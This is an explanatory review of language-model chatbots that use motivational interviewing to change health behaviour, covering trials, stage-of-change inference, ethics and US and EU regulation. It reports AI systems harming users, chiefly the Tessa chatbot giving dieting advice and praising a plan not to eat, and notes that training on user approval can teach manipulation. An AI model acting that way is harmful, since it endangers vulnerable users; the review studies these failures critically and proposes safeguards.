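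Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change*, trained three Chinese-language models on 2,000 counselling conversations that GPT-4 had rewritten in the style of MI. Two researchers played clients in 30 conversations with the models. Raters scored these conversations alongside 30 AnnoMI sessions translated into Chinese, without knowing which transcripts came from a model. The models came close to the human counsellors on MITI's overall ratings, but they made fewer complex reflections and fewer reflections per question.

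The clients in this study were human, but their instructions resembled those of a simulated client. Each had hidden reasons for the behaviour, and only a counsellor who addressed those reasons could trigger the client's motivation to change. These studies show that language models can produce mostly MI-consistent conversations at about the level of a beginner, or better on some measures, but they do not show that these conversations help anyone change.

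### A comparison with existing materials

A large trial about vaccination shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Penn LDI's *How the U.S. Can Regulate AI Without Stifling Health Care Innovation* describes the trial, which Neil Sehgal and colleagues published in June 2026. The researchers recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom whose children could have the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), a cause of cervical cancer, but had not had it or might not have. They randomly assigned each parent to one of four conditions:

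- no message
- at least three minutes with their own government's written materials
- three minutes with a GPT-4o chatbot in its default persuasive style
- three minutes with a version of the chatbot that gave shorter, more conversational replies

Parents then rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to have the child vaccinated within twelve months. Compared with no message, the written materials raised this intention by 0.53 standard deviations, the default chatbot by 0.48 and the conversational one by 0.33. According to ReachMD's *LLM Chatbot Conversations and Parental HPV Vaccine Intentions in a Trial* (2026), the materials and the conversational chatbot still had an effect after 15 days, but after 45 days only the materials did. No group reported more vaccinations than the parents who received no message.

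The researchers could have reported only that three minutes with a chatbot raised parents' intentions by up to half a standard deviation over no intervention, but they also compared the chatbot with written materials. In Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools*, senior author Sharath Chandra Guntuku says that "comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test". MIBot has not yet been shown even to outperform no intervention, though its developers plan a randomised trial against a simpler digital programme.

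Unlike MI counsellors, the vaccination chatbots set out to persuade, and their three-minute conversations left little time to explore anyone's ambivalence. A longer MI conversation might have had a more lasting effect. The vaccination result is also less conclusive than it looks, because parents who meant to act within a year could easily have done nothing in the first 45 days. Researchers can make vaccination itself the main outcome, as Hou (2025) did in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, a trial randomised through schools in China.

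### From readiness to behaviour

MIBot's developers rely on earlier findings that the rulers, especially confidence, predict quitting. Prediction alone does not show that raising smokers' confidence will help them quit. Confident smokers may quit more often because they are less dependent on nicotine or have quit before, and a conversation would not change either of these.

A rough calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose that 10% of smokers quit, and that future quitters start out 0.46 standard deviations more confident than the rest. (This is the average effect that Norcross and colleagues found for readiness in psychotherapy.) Suppose also that a chatbot raises everyone's confidence by 0.7 standard deviations, which is roughly what the smokers gained after talking to MIBot. If the new confidence worked just like the confidence people already had, the odds of quitting would be multiplied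 by:

*e*^(0.46 × 0.7) ≈ 1.38

If greater confidence itself helps smokers quit, a twenty-minute conversation would raise the quit rate from 10% to about 13%, which would be worthwhile. But if confidence is only a sign of some other advantage, the rate would stay at 10%. A trial would need about 1,800 smokers in each group to distinguish these rates, many times more than any study of a language-model MI counsellor has included.

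In the vaccination trial, intentions rose by up to half a standard deviation without a detectable change in behaviour, which is a reason for caution. MIBot's data are ambiguous. Confidence rose by 2.2 points among smokers who tried to quit in the week after the conversation and by 1.5 among the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Those who tried gave their final rating after the attempt, so the attempt may have raised their confidence rather than resulted from it.

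Trials that measured behaviour directly are scarce. *New Doc on the Block*, a review of AI systems that deliver MI, found 15 studies, only three of them randomised trials. All three tested chatbots for smokers or compared styles of counselling, and two compared an MI chatbot with a deliberately confrontational one. A better result for the MI chatbot would show that manner matters, but not how MI compares with other options a smoker might consider, such as a leaflet or a telephone helpline.

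Studies without a control group are more common. Abroms, Wysota and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-Based Chatbot for Help Quitting Smoking via Text Messaging*, followed 23 smokers for four weeks, mainly to see whether people would use and accept the chatbot. In *Chatting your way to quitting*, 18.6% of chatbot users stayed off cigarettes continuously. This rate looks high compared with those in most trials, but that may be because people who take up a quitting programme and keep using it are unusually determined, so the researchers rightly call for randomised trials.

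*When LLMs Can't Help* (2025), a seven-week randomised trial on nutrition with 81 people, tested the effect of language models separately from the rest of the programme. Researchers added two features to an existing rule-based chatbot. One language model reworded the chatbot's messages to make them more varied, and a second, specially trained model gave nutritional counselling. The trial compared versions with and without these features. The additions were disappointing, although language models had looked promising in earlier tests that did not follow real users.

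### Which techniques go with quitting

Transcripts of human counselling may show what an agent should say to help people quit smoking. *Behavior Change Techniques Associated With Abstinence in a Chat-Based Smoking Cessation Intervention* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) analyses WhatsApp conversations between trained counsellors and smokers in Hong Kong, from a programme that had worked in an earlier randomised trial. All the counsellors were human, so the study doesn't test how well a language model could say the same things.

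The study used an unusually reliable measure of quitting. It counted people as having quit only if a breath test for carbon monoxide and a saliva test for a by-product of nicotine confirmed it. Of the 624 smokers offered the chats, 230 sent at least one message, and 17.4% of those had quit after six months, compared with 3.3% of the 394 who never replied. The quit rate for everyone offered the chats was therefore about 8.5%. When they joined, 54.5% of the people who went on to reply intended to quit within thirty days, compared with 27% of those who did not, so the difference in quit rates cannot all be attributed to the chats.

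Li and colleagues checked each of the 230 conversations for 43 techniques and found 35 of the techniques in use. They then used four machine-learning methods to pick out the techniques that best predicted quitting, and kept the three techniques that at least three methods had chosen. The risk ratios below compare conversations that included each technique with those that did not, adjusted for age, nicotine dependence, intention to quit and other differences.

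| Technique | Conversations that included it | Risk ratio for having quit at six months (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for having stopped smoking | 31 | 6.0 (3.0 to 11.9) |
| Information on the consequences of smoking and quitting | 28 | 2.9 (1.4 to 5.9) |
| Information on withdrawal symptoms | 24 | 2.7 (1.3 to 5.6) |

The rewards included praise and money. A counsellor can reward someone for quitting only after they have quit, so the ratio for rewards, the largest in the table, is also the least convincing. Li and colleagues acknowledge this. Rewards were also the only technique that at least three methods selected at both three and six months. Information on withdrawal met that standard only at three months, and information on consequences only at six. About 40 of the 230 people had quit, a small number for judging so many techniques.

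The study cannot show whether reflective listening works, because counsellors used it in every conversation. They assessed a smoker's readiness in only three conversations. Exploring reasons for and against quitting, which is close to the centre of MI, appeared in a third of the conversations, but only one of the four methods selected it.

The results suggest that smokers who want to quit may need some information, which MI leaves room for. An agent trained mainly to produce reflections could fail to tell Dennis, the invented bus driver, that the irritability of his first few days without cigarettes will pass. The results don't show that MI is useless to smokers, or that an agent should lecture them about lung disease.

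### No test of the stages themselves

In the trials so far, the people being compared differed in much more than whether their counsellor used stages.

| Study | People | What the researchers compared | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIBot | 106 smokers | Ratings before and after, with no control group | One week |
| CounselLLM | 24 people who wanted to eat better | The plain model, or the same model with MI, stage theory and examples | Straight after |
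| Aimi | 18 people pretending to be inactive | A language model, a human and a scripted chatbot | Straight after |
| HPV vaccination | 1,297 parents | Two chatbots, official materials or no message | 45 days |
| *When LLMs Can’t Help* | 81 people | A nutrition chatbot with or without language-model features | Seven weeks |

CounselLLM comes closest to a test of stages, because both agents used the same underlying model. But its developers added stage theory together with a counsellor's role, MI techniques, facts about diet and sample replies, and any of these could have produced the rise in intention. CounselLLM also didn't need to infer a client's stage, because its developers designed it for contemplators and recruited only them. Removing only the stage theory from its instructions would have tested the theory's effect much more directly.

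Randomised trials can test single parts of an agent. *LLM-based conversational agents for behaviour change support* (Meyer and Elsweiler, 2025) reports one that assessed the use of MI techniques in MIcha, a GPT-4 chatbot. A similar trial for stages would give two groups the same agent but let it infer and use the client's stage in only one group. A third group could have an agent that received a randomly chosen stage. If that agent did as well as the one that inferred the stage, the accuracy of the inference would not matter.

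Such a trial should first measure how clients respond in conversation, which is a more sensitive outcome than quitting. Stage inference added half a percentage point to CAMI's success with simulated clients. If it also raised a real quit rate from 10% to 10.5%, researchers would need about 58,000 smokers in each group to detect the difference. They could start by switching the stage information on or off at random for each of the agent's replies and recording whether the client answers with change talk or sustain talk. A hundred conversations as long as those smokers had with MIBot would provide about two thousand such answers. If using the stage made no difference to the client's next message, a larger trial of quitting would be hard to justify.

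## Risks, consent and limits when users are vulnerable

An MI counsellor chooses the direction of the conversation, and the client supplies the reasons for going that way. Critics have asked since the 1990s whether this respects clients or manipulates them. The question is harder when software steers the conversation, because the company behind it may choose the goal, profit from the result and never meet the client. The best-documented harm comes from Tessa, a chatbot meant to help prevent eating disorders, which gave users weight-loss advice. Evidence for other dangers, such as missing a crisis or selling readiness data, comes mostly from similar cases.

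### When a counsellor may steer

Miller (2012), in *Equipoise and Equanimity in Motivational Interviewing*, argues that counsellors should decide consciously whether to steer a client. He calls deliberate neutrality "equipoise". He thinks a counsellor should stay neutral when a client is deciding whether to have children, but he would steer a client who is injecting heroin mixed with methamphetamine towards stopping. He feels "a little more swayed" about a teenager deciding whether to use condoms, and he would not stay neutral with a drunk driver, who endangers other people.

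For doubtful cases he uses a test from a colleague, Terri Moyers. She imagines a waitress who works ten hours a day and whose taxes help pay the counsellor's salary, and asks whether the waitress would accept a counsellor who had no opinion about this client's choice. The test suits a public clinic, where the people who pay have no private interest in what the client decides, but it works less well for a commercial app, whose investors may have a strong one.

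Neutrality also takes effort, because people tend to move towards a position they have heard themselves argue for. A counsellor who reflects one side more often will therefore influence the client's decision without meaning to. In 1966 Charles Truax analysed transcripts of Carl Rogers's sessions and found that even Rogers responded selectively to certain kinds of statement, although Rogers denied it. Miller's remedy is a decisional balance, in which the counsellor gives the pros and cons equal attention in every question, reflection and summary.

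A developer cannot make an agent neutral just by telling it to be. If a client gives ten reasons for each of two options, and the agent reflects eight of the reasons for the first and three for the second, it is steering the client toward the first, even if it was instructed to be neutral. A developer can detect this by counting the reflections.

Miller and Rollnick set a second limit, which concerns the counsellor's own interests. In *Ethical challenges in the Applications of Motivational Interviewing in HIV Care*, Black and Forsberg (2020) quote them as saying it would be unethical to use MI to sell a product, fill beds in a private clinic or get people's consent to take part in research.

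### The charge of manipulation

Defenders of MI reply to the charge by appealing to autonomy. Miller and Rollnick write that MI cannot work unless the change fits the client's own goals or values. If they are right, a counsellor using MI can only help clients do what they already have some reason to do.

Black and Forsberg doubt that this is enough. A bookmaker could use MI to encourage a thrill-seeker to place large bets, and the bets would fit their desires. They also question the claim itself. Drawing out any statement in favour of a choice may influence what people do, whether or not it reflects a deeply held value. A client who spends half an hour giving reasons for one option may never properly consider the reasons against it.

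Miller's explanation of how MI works gives this objection some support. He attributes the effect partly to people's general wish to be consistent with what they have said, and that wish could apply to a passing remark as well as to a settled value. But Black and Forsberg's argument is theoretical. It shows that MI could move people against their values, but not how often this happens.

In MI, counsellors should also act with compassion, which means pursuing the client's welfare. That rules out the bookmaker, but not a well-meaning mistake, such as an oncologist steering a patient towards another round of chemotherapy that will do no good. The oncologist may also be right about a treatment that the patient has firmly refused. Steering the patient would then serve their welfare but fail to respect their autonomy, and MI provides no way to settle the conflict.

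Black and Forsberg conclude that someone has to judge each use of MI from outside the method, weighing the likely benefit against the risk of manipulation. They add that the alternatives need the same scrutiny, since a lecture or no help may be worse. The judgement is fairly easy for smoking, because quitting brings large benefits and many smokers already want to quit. An agent may reasonably steer Dennis, the invented bus driver, towards quitting, but it should stay neutral if he asks whether to tell his manager about it.

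### A company with a stake in the answer

Black and Forsberg argue against leaving this judgement to individual practitioners or institutions. With a commercial agent, the company usually makes that judgement, and it often has a stake in what the client does.

Suppose Dennis pays £10 a month for a counselling app. The company earns £20 if he quits smoking and cancels after two months, but £120 if he stays in contemplation for a year. It could keep him there without anyone planning to, by choosing whichever version of the agent people use for longest or by training the agent on users' approval, which can teach a model to manipulate them. An insurer that pays for each client who sets a quit date would create the opposite pressure, and the agent might push people into plans too early.

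Taken strictly, Miller and Rollnick's rule would exclude almost every commercial counsellor. It would also be a problem for human therapists in private practice, who earn more when clients come back. A more workable version would require that the agent's funder not gain more from one of the client's choices than from another. A health service that pays a flat fee per client comes close to meeting this requirement, while a maker of nicotine patches does not, even though patches can help people quit.

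Clients also need to know who set the goal and who will see what they say. One user asked the chatbot Tessa whether it would be the only one to know if they told it something. Tessa replied that its main purpose was to support them and suggested going back to the programme. Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022), in *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*, list this exchange as a technical fault, a conversation loop. It was also a failure of consent, because the user wanted to know about privacy before confiding in the chatbot. The programme's introduction had covered privacy, but this user evidently needed the answer again.

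### The wrong goal

A client can be fully ready to make a change that would harm them. For example, a 19-year-old woman might tell a weight-loss agent that she rates the importance of losing weight at nine out of ten, is sure she can do it, and skipped lunch today. An agent that uses the stages of change would place her in the preparation stage and help her plan. The usual coding rules would count skipping lunch as a step already taken, which is one of the strongest forms of change talk.

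If Ella is already underweight, every correct step in the loop brings her closer to harm. The model infers her stage correctly and chooses a move that suits it, and her confidence may well rise. A developer who looked only at those results would count the conversation as a success.

The chatbot Tessa is the nearest real case, although it neither used MI nor inferred stages. University researchers built it to deliver a cognitive-behavioural programme to women at risk of an eating disorder, and the company Cass ran it. The US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) promoted Tessa while closing its own telephone helpline. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Sharon Maxwell, who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked Tessa that May how it supported people with eating disorders. It soon told her that she could lose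 one to two pounds a week and gave her a daily calorie limit. Becker's Behavioral Health's *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down AI chatbot* reports that it also suggested weekly weighing and measuring body fat with skinfold calipers. NEDA withdrew Tessa less than a day after receiving Maxwell's screenshots.

The researchers had designed Tessa to use only prewritten replies. Cass's founder said that a 2022 upgrade had added a feature that could generate new answers, and that NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive said that nobody had told the organisation about the change and that NEDA would have refused it. A randomised trial with 700 women had tested Tessa with prewritten replies, but that offers little assurance about a version that writes its own. The same applies to any counsellor agent whose developer replaces the underlying language model after testing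 the agent.

However, generated text does not explain every complaint about Tessa. In October 2022, the head of another eating-disorder charity complained that Tessa had told her to replace "unhealthy" snacks with fruit. Cass said this advice came from the prewritten script, but the psychologist who had helped lead Tessa's design denied that her team had written it.

Chan and colleagues, who built Tessa, had found similar problems in its early logs. Asked to set a small goal for healthy eating, one user answered "Don't eat", and Tessa replied with "pat yourself on the back". Another user said she had felt best about her body when she was underweight and could see her bones, and Tessa called it "awesome" that she could recognise a moment of confidence. The researchers replaced much of the praise with neutral wording. In the first case, the new reply thanked the user for thinking about the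 question but still did not address the plan not to eat.

MI counsellors also affirm effort, so a counsellor agent could make the same mistake. The agent needs to identify the goal of a step before praising it.

Most of Tessa's early users were not screened for eating disorders. Only 210 of the 2,409 had completed the researchers' survey, which excluded people who already had one. The others came through social media. A public smoking or fitness agent will also have users its designers did not have in mind.

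General chatbots have shown a related weakness. *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas* (Sheen, Mullarkey and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots with scripts for ten fictitious adolescents aged 10 to 15, two of whom had signs of an eating disorder and wanted to lose weight in secret. The chatbots discouraged drastic dieting and recommended talking to a trusted adult. But they usually listed advice without first asking for more information, and some of the advice encouraged restricting food, such as drinking water to avoid snacking. The tests used ChatGPT 3.5 and an early version of Claude around the start of 2024, so they are weak evidence about today's models, but asking a question before giving advice is still a sensible precaution.

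These accounts document harmful advice, not its effect on anyone's health. Maxwell was trying the chatbot out and recognised what was wrong with its answers, but a user who was ill at the time might not have.

### A crisis that looks like reluctance

Someone in despair can sound like someone who doesn't want to change. Suppose Dennis writes, "What's the point? I won't be around much longer anyway." An agent that sorts messages into change talk, sustain talk and neutral talk could easily count this as sustain talk. It would then lower its estimate of his readiness, move him back to the precontemplation stage and remind him that the choice is his. That might be a good reply to a reluctant smoker, but it would be dangerous if Dennis were thinking of suicide.

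Tessa's logs contain milder versions of this error. When it invited users to post an unretouched photo of themselves, one replied, "Not in this quarantine." Tessa answered that it was fine not to feel ready yet, treating an external obstacle as a lack of readiness. Another user wrote that they hated their appearance, had no friends and had achieved nothing, and Tessa told them to keep recognising their great qualities. Gizmodo reporters tested the chatbot shortly before its withdrawal and found that it failed to respond to "I hate my body".

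A stage-guided agent could plausibly mistake a suicidal client for an unwilling one, but these logs do not document that harm, since none of these users was necessarily in danger. Tests on simulated clients would be unlikely to reveal it, because none of the actions that Yang and colleagues' simulator allows in precontemplation signals an emergency. An agent could do well in hundreds of such conversations without meeting a client at risk.

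False alarms also do harm. One of Tessa's users wrote that negative talk about her body was only "hurting myself". The phrase set off the crisis module, which asked whether she had recently thought about taking her life. She said no, but the conversation looped for ten more lines until she wrote "I broke the bot" and left for good.

### Change talk without a choice

MI relies on clients voicing their own reasons, but software can limit which reasons they can voice. Olafsson, O'Leary and Bickmore (2019) tested this in *Coerced Change-talk with Conversational Agents Promotes Confidence in Behavior Change*, using two agents that drew on ideas from MI, one to promote physical activity and the other to promote eating fruit and vegetables. In one version of the conversations, users could speak both for and against changing, while in the other they could reply only with change talk.

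The same people tried the different versions. Both agents raised motivation, confidence and self-efficacy within a single session. Confidence rose significantly more when users could express only change talk.

This complicates the defence of MI based on autonomy. Miller writes that people do not take in what they say under obvious coercion, such as a gun to the head. A menu with no option to disagree is much less obvious, and users may not have noticed the omission or may not have minded it. They may also have given higher ratings to stay consistent with what they had just selected, without becoming any more able to change. The study measured gains within one session, so it doesn't show that anyone ate more vegetables. It also cannot show whether an agent could create a motive that someone lacks, because many people already think that exercise and vegetables are good for them.

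The result does show that higher confidence doesn't prove a conversation was free. The smokers who talked to MIBot gained mainly in confidence, and a developer could increase that gain by making it harder to disagree. Those smokers typed their own replies, but many chat apps offer buttons with suggested ones. If Dennis's buttons read "I'd do it for my grandson", "I could cut down" and "Tell me more", he would have to type out an objection himself. An agent can also make disagreement harder by asking leading questions or by not reflecting what he says against quitting.

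The experiment documents the effect on confidence, but the harm, though plausible, is harder to document. A client who cannot easily object may agree to a plan that does not suit her, or may never mention the pregnancy or illness that makes the plan unsafe. Designers can reduce this risk with little effort by including a way to say no in every menu.

### Readiness as sales data

A readiness profile would be useful to advertisers. Dennis rates his desire to quit at 8 out of 10 and his confidence that he will succeed at 3, which makes him a likely customer for an expensive programme that promises results. Advertisers could also use the reasons he gives in the conversation. A company selling nicotine patches could show him a picture of a man carrying his grandson upstairs, and one selling vapes could promise him ten minutes to himself after a shift.

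Companies have already misused similar health data. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission required BetterHelp, an online therapy company, to pay $7.8 million over charges that it had shared customers' health information with Facebook and other advertisers after promising to keep it private. That case involved email addresses and intake questionnaire answers. A stage-guided agent would hold more revealing information, because after every message it updates its estimate of what the client wants, fears and intends.

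An agent could misuse the profile without sharing it, for example by recommending its owner's products when a client's commitment is strongest. Miller and Rollnick rule out this kind of selling, and the client might struggle to tell it from counselling.

### The European Union's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* adds that authorities have been able to enforce them since August 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

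The ban on manipulation applies only if four conditions hold together:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or in fact do so, by seriously impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. The result causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

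An agent that helps Dennis quit smoking would almost certainly pass. Even if a regulator considered its selective reflections manipulative, helping him quit is not a significant harm. The Future of Privacy Forum describes the threshold as high, partly because the conditions must all be met at once.

The ban fits the wrong-goal case much better. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which are not binding, give the example of a well-being chatbot designed to steer people towards a healthy lifestyle. The ban applies if the chatbot exploits users' vulnerabilities so that some of them take up dangerous habits, such as exercising without rest or water, and is likely to harm them seriously, even if the company never intended this. The same reasoning might apply to a weight-loss agent that coached Ella.

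The guidelines also cover manipulation that a system learns in training, including by exploiting human feedback. But they exempt incidental manipulative behaviour if the company has taken suitable precautions. Whether the exemption applied would therefore depend largely on what the company had tested and what it did about the faults it found.

A second ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability because of their age, disability or social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely. The European Commission's example, a therapeutic chatbot that influences people with mental disabilities to buy expensive medical products, is close to the case of readiness data. The list of vulnerabilities does not include ambivalence or craving a cigarette. A severe eating disorder might count as a disability, because the Act's definition includes long-term mental impairments,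 but a regulator would have to decide each case.

Under Recital 29, an explanatory passage in the Act, the bans should not affect lawful medical practices such as psychological treatment when practitioners follow medical standards, for example by getting the patient's explicit consent. A clinic that uses an agent as part of treatment would have a stronger claim to this exception than an app marketed as a wellness product.

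Data protection law probably matters more than the AI Act for everyday misuse of readiness scores. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to use personal data fairly, which rules out misleading or unjustifiably harmful uses. A score linked to an identifiable client is personal data, so the rule covers it even without proof that the client suffered significant harm.

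### Laws in the United States

Illinois has gone furthest in restricting automated therapy. The governor signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* on 1 August 2025 (IDFPR, *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois*, 2025). It prohibits anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The state can fine offenders up to $10,000 per violation.

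Licensed professionals may use AI for paperwork and similar support. They may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, detect emotions or mental states, or hold "therapeutic communication" with clients. That term includes interacting with clients to understand or reflect their thoughts, emotions or experiences, and working with them on therapeutic goals. This is close to a description of MI. A therapist in Chicago who let a stage-guided agent talk to her clients about their drinking would probably break the law in two ways, because the conversations would be therapeutic communication and inferring readiness could count as detecting a mental state.

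The Act is less clear about public apps that help people quit smoking. It defines therapy as services to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental or behavioural health, which could include help with nicotine addiction. But it exempts self-help materials and educational resources that are open to the public and do not claim to offer therapy. A company might argue that its agent is an interactive self-help book. If that argument succeeded, the law would allow people to use the agent unsupervised on their phones but forbid it in a clinic, where a professional could supervise it.

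*Illinois Enacts Law Regulating AI with Sweeping Implications for Behavioral Health Delivery* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, compares the Act with efforts in Utah and Colorado. Utah's 2025 law is more permissive. It allows mental health chatbots, but companies must tell users that they are talking to AI. Companies may not sell users' identifiable health information or use what users type to target most advertising at them. These rules address the misuse of readiness data more directly than the Illinois Act does, although they apply only to chatbots that a reasonable person would expect to provide therapy or help with a mental health condition.

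California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, covers "companion chatbots", which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have a published procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts and disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could be misled. The definition probably excludes an agent that counsels Dennis once about smoking, but it might include one that remembers his grandson and checks in every week.

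The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to treat or prevent disease. In a 2022 policy on health software, the agency said it did not plan to enforce the usual requirements for certain low-risk products, including programs that give motivational guidance to smokers trying to quit. The policy predates language-model counsellors. When the agency's advisers met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health, it had not authorised any. A company that claimed its agent treats depression or alcohol dependence would have much more reason to expect FDA review than one that offered encouragement to smokers.

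### A goal the client can change or drop

An agent should begin by asking what the client wants, as Zeng and Nakano's system can, and should treat the answer as provisional because the goal may have to change. Black and Forsberg give the example of HIV medication. Taking it irregularly can make the virus resistant, so if a patient keeps missing doses, it may be better to stop encouraging adherence and discuss whether to take the medication at all.

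A client's goal can be unsafe, as Ella's case shows. A weight-loss agent should therefore ask about weight and eating before it accepts a goal, and it should have a list of goals it will not pursue. It also needs a neutral mode for choices where no option is clearly better. If it used that mode for every choice, a full review of pros and cons could weaken an ambivalent person's commitment to a change that would help them.

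Users who want to drop the goal must be able to stop the messages. A fault in Tessa's system prevented some users from doing so. After one typed "STOP" and "GO AWAY", Tessa confirmed that it would no longer make contact first, but it then sent another message and the exchange went on for 18 more lines. The fault appeared only after the developers added a system-wide reminder, so developers should retest whether users can stop the messages after every update.

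### Telling clients what the agent has inferred

If an agent acts on a client's stage of change, it can tell the client in everyday words how ready they seem and ask whether they agree. It could say to Dennis, "It sounds as if you'd like to quit, but not this winter. Is that right?" He could then correct a mistake before the agent planned around it.

The evidence for this safeguard is indirect. Inferred stages are often wrong, as Luo and colleagues found with small language models, and the client is best placed to correct them. But a client who is told he is "not ready" may take that as final and decide not to try, so it is safer to give him a description he can dispute than a score.

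Disclosure should also cover what the agent stores and who can see it. The Illinois Act's definition of consent is a useful standard, even for agents the Act does not cover. Under that definition, a person does not consent by accepting general terms of use that mix the description of the AI with unrelated information.

### Crisis checks that override the policy

A crisis check should run on every message, before the agent estimates readiness or chooses a move. If the check finds a possible emergency, the agent should stop following its usual policy. Chan and colleagues kept Tessa's crisis module active for this reason, although they switched off other keyword triggers that had been interrupting conversations.

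Even an accurate check for crises will produce many false alarms, because real crises are rare. Suppose that 20 in every 10,000 conversations involve a crisis, and that the check catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the others.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real crisis | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| No crisis | 200 | 9,780 | 9,980 |

Only 19 of the 219 alarms, about 9%, are real. A stricter check would reduce the false alarms but miss more people in danger. A better solution is to make false alarms less disruptive. The agent could ask directly and kindly whether the client is safe, offer a crisis line, and return to the conversation if the answer clearly gives no cause for concern. An agent that fails to return can get stuck in a loop, as Tessa did.

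### Handing over to a person

Human support can improve an automated programme. Chan and colleagues based Tessa on an online programme, and they cite a comparison in which some guidance and encouragement from a human moderator improved that programme's results. In one of the smoking studies by Albers and colleagues, an earlier message from a human coach also slightly raised people's effort. In both cases the humans were giving encouragement and feedback rather than responding to a crisis, so neither result shows that handing a user over to a person works in an emergency.

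A handover also requires someone to be available. In the invented example, 219 alarms at 20 minutes each would take 73 hours of a trained person's time for every 10,000 conversations. Many services can provide that time, but only if they plan for it. NEDA was closing its helpline, which had run for more than 20 years, just as it began to promote Tessa. An organisation that replaces its staff with an agent may be removing the people the agent should send its most vulnerable users to.

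### Logs that outsiders can check

Reading transcripts is the best supported of these safeguards, because it found faults in Tessa. Seven reviewers read more than 150,000 messages between the chatbot and its users over about six months. They found the harmful praise, the loops and the misread replies, and rewrote the responses. After 10 March 2020, when many of these changes were in place, they checked another 26,305 lines of user comments and found only a few minor errors.

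However, the review took at most 60 hours in total, or about a second and a half per message. The researchers did not use a fixed standard for what counted as a problem or measure how much the reviewers agreed. They also could not show that the changes improved users' experience or the programme's effectiveness.

Chan and colleagues recommended continuing the reviews even after developers consider a chatbot finished, because any change can introduce new faults. In 2023, Maxwell's screenshots led NEDA to withdraw Tessa. An outside auditor with access to the logs might have found Tessa's advice sooner, particularly if the audit had started with conversations about food and weight.

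A stage-guided agent's log should include the transcript, the model version, the inferred stage, the chosen move and any product the agent mentioned. An auditor could then check whether the agent reflects both sides when it is supposed to be neutral, or whether it recommends its owner's products more often to people with low confidence. These records are as sensitive as a therapist's notes, so auditors should work with names removed where possible, and clients should know before they begin that someone may read what they write.
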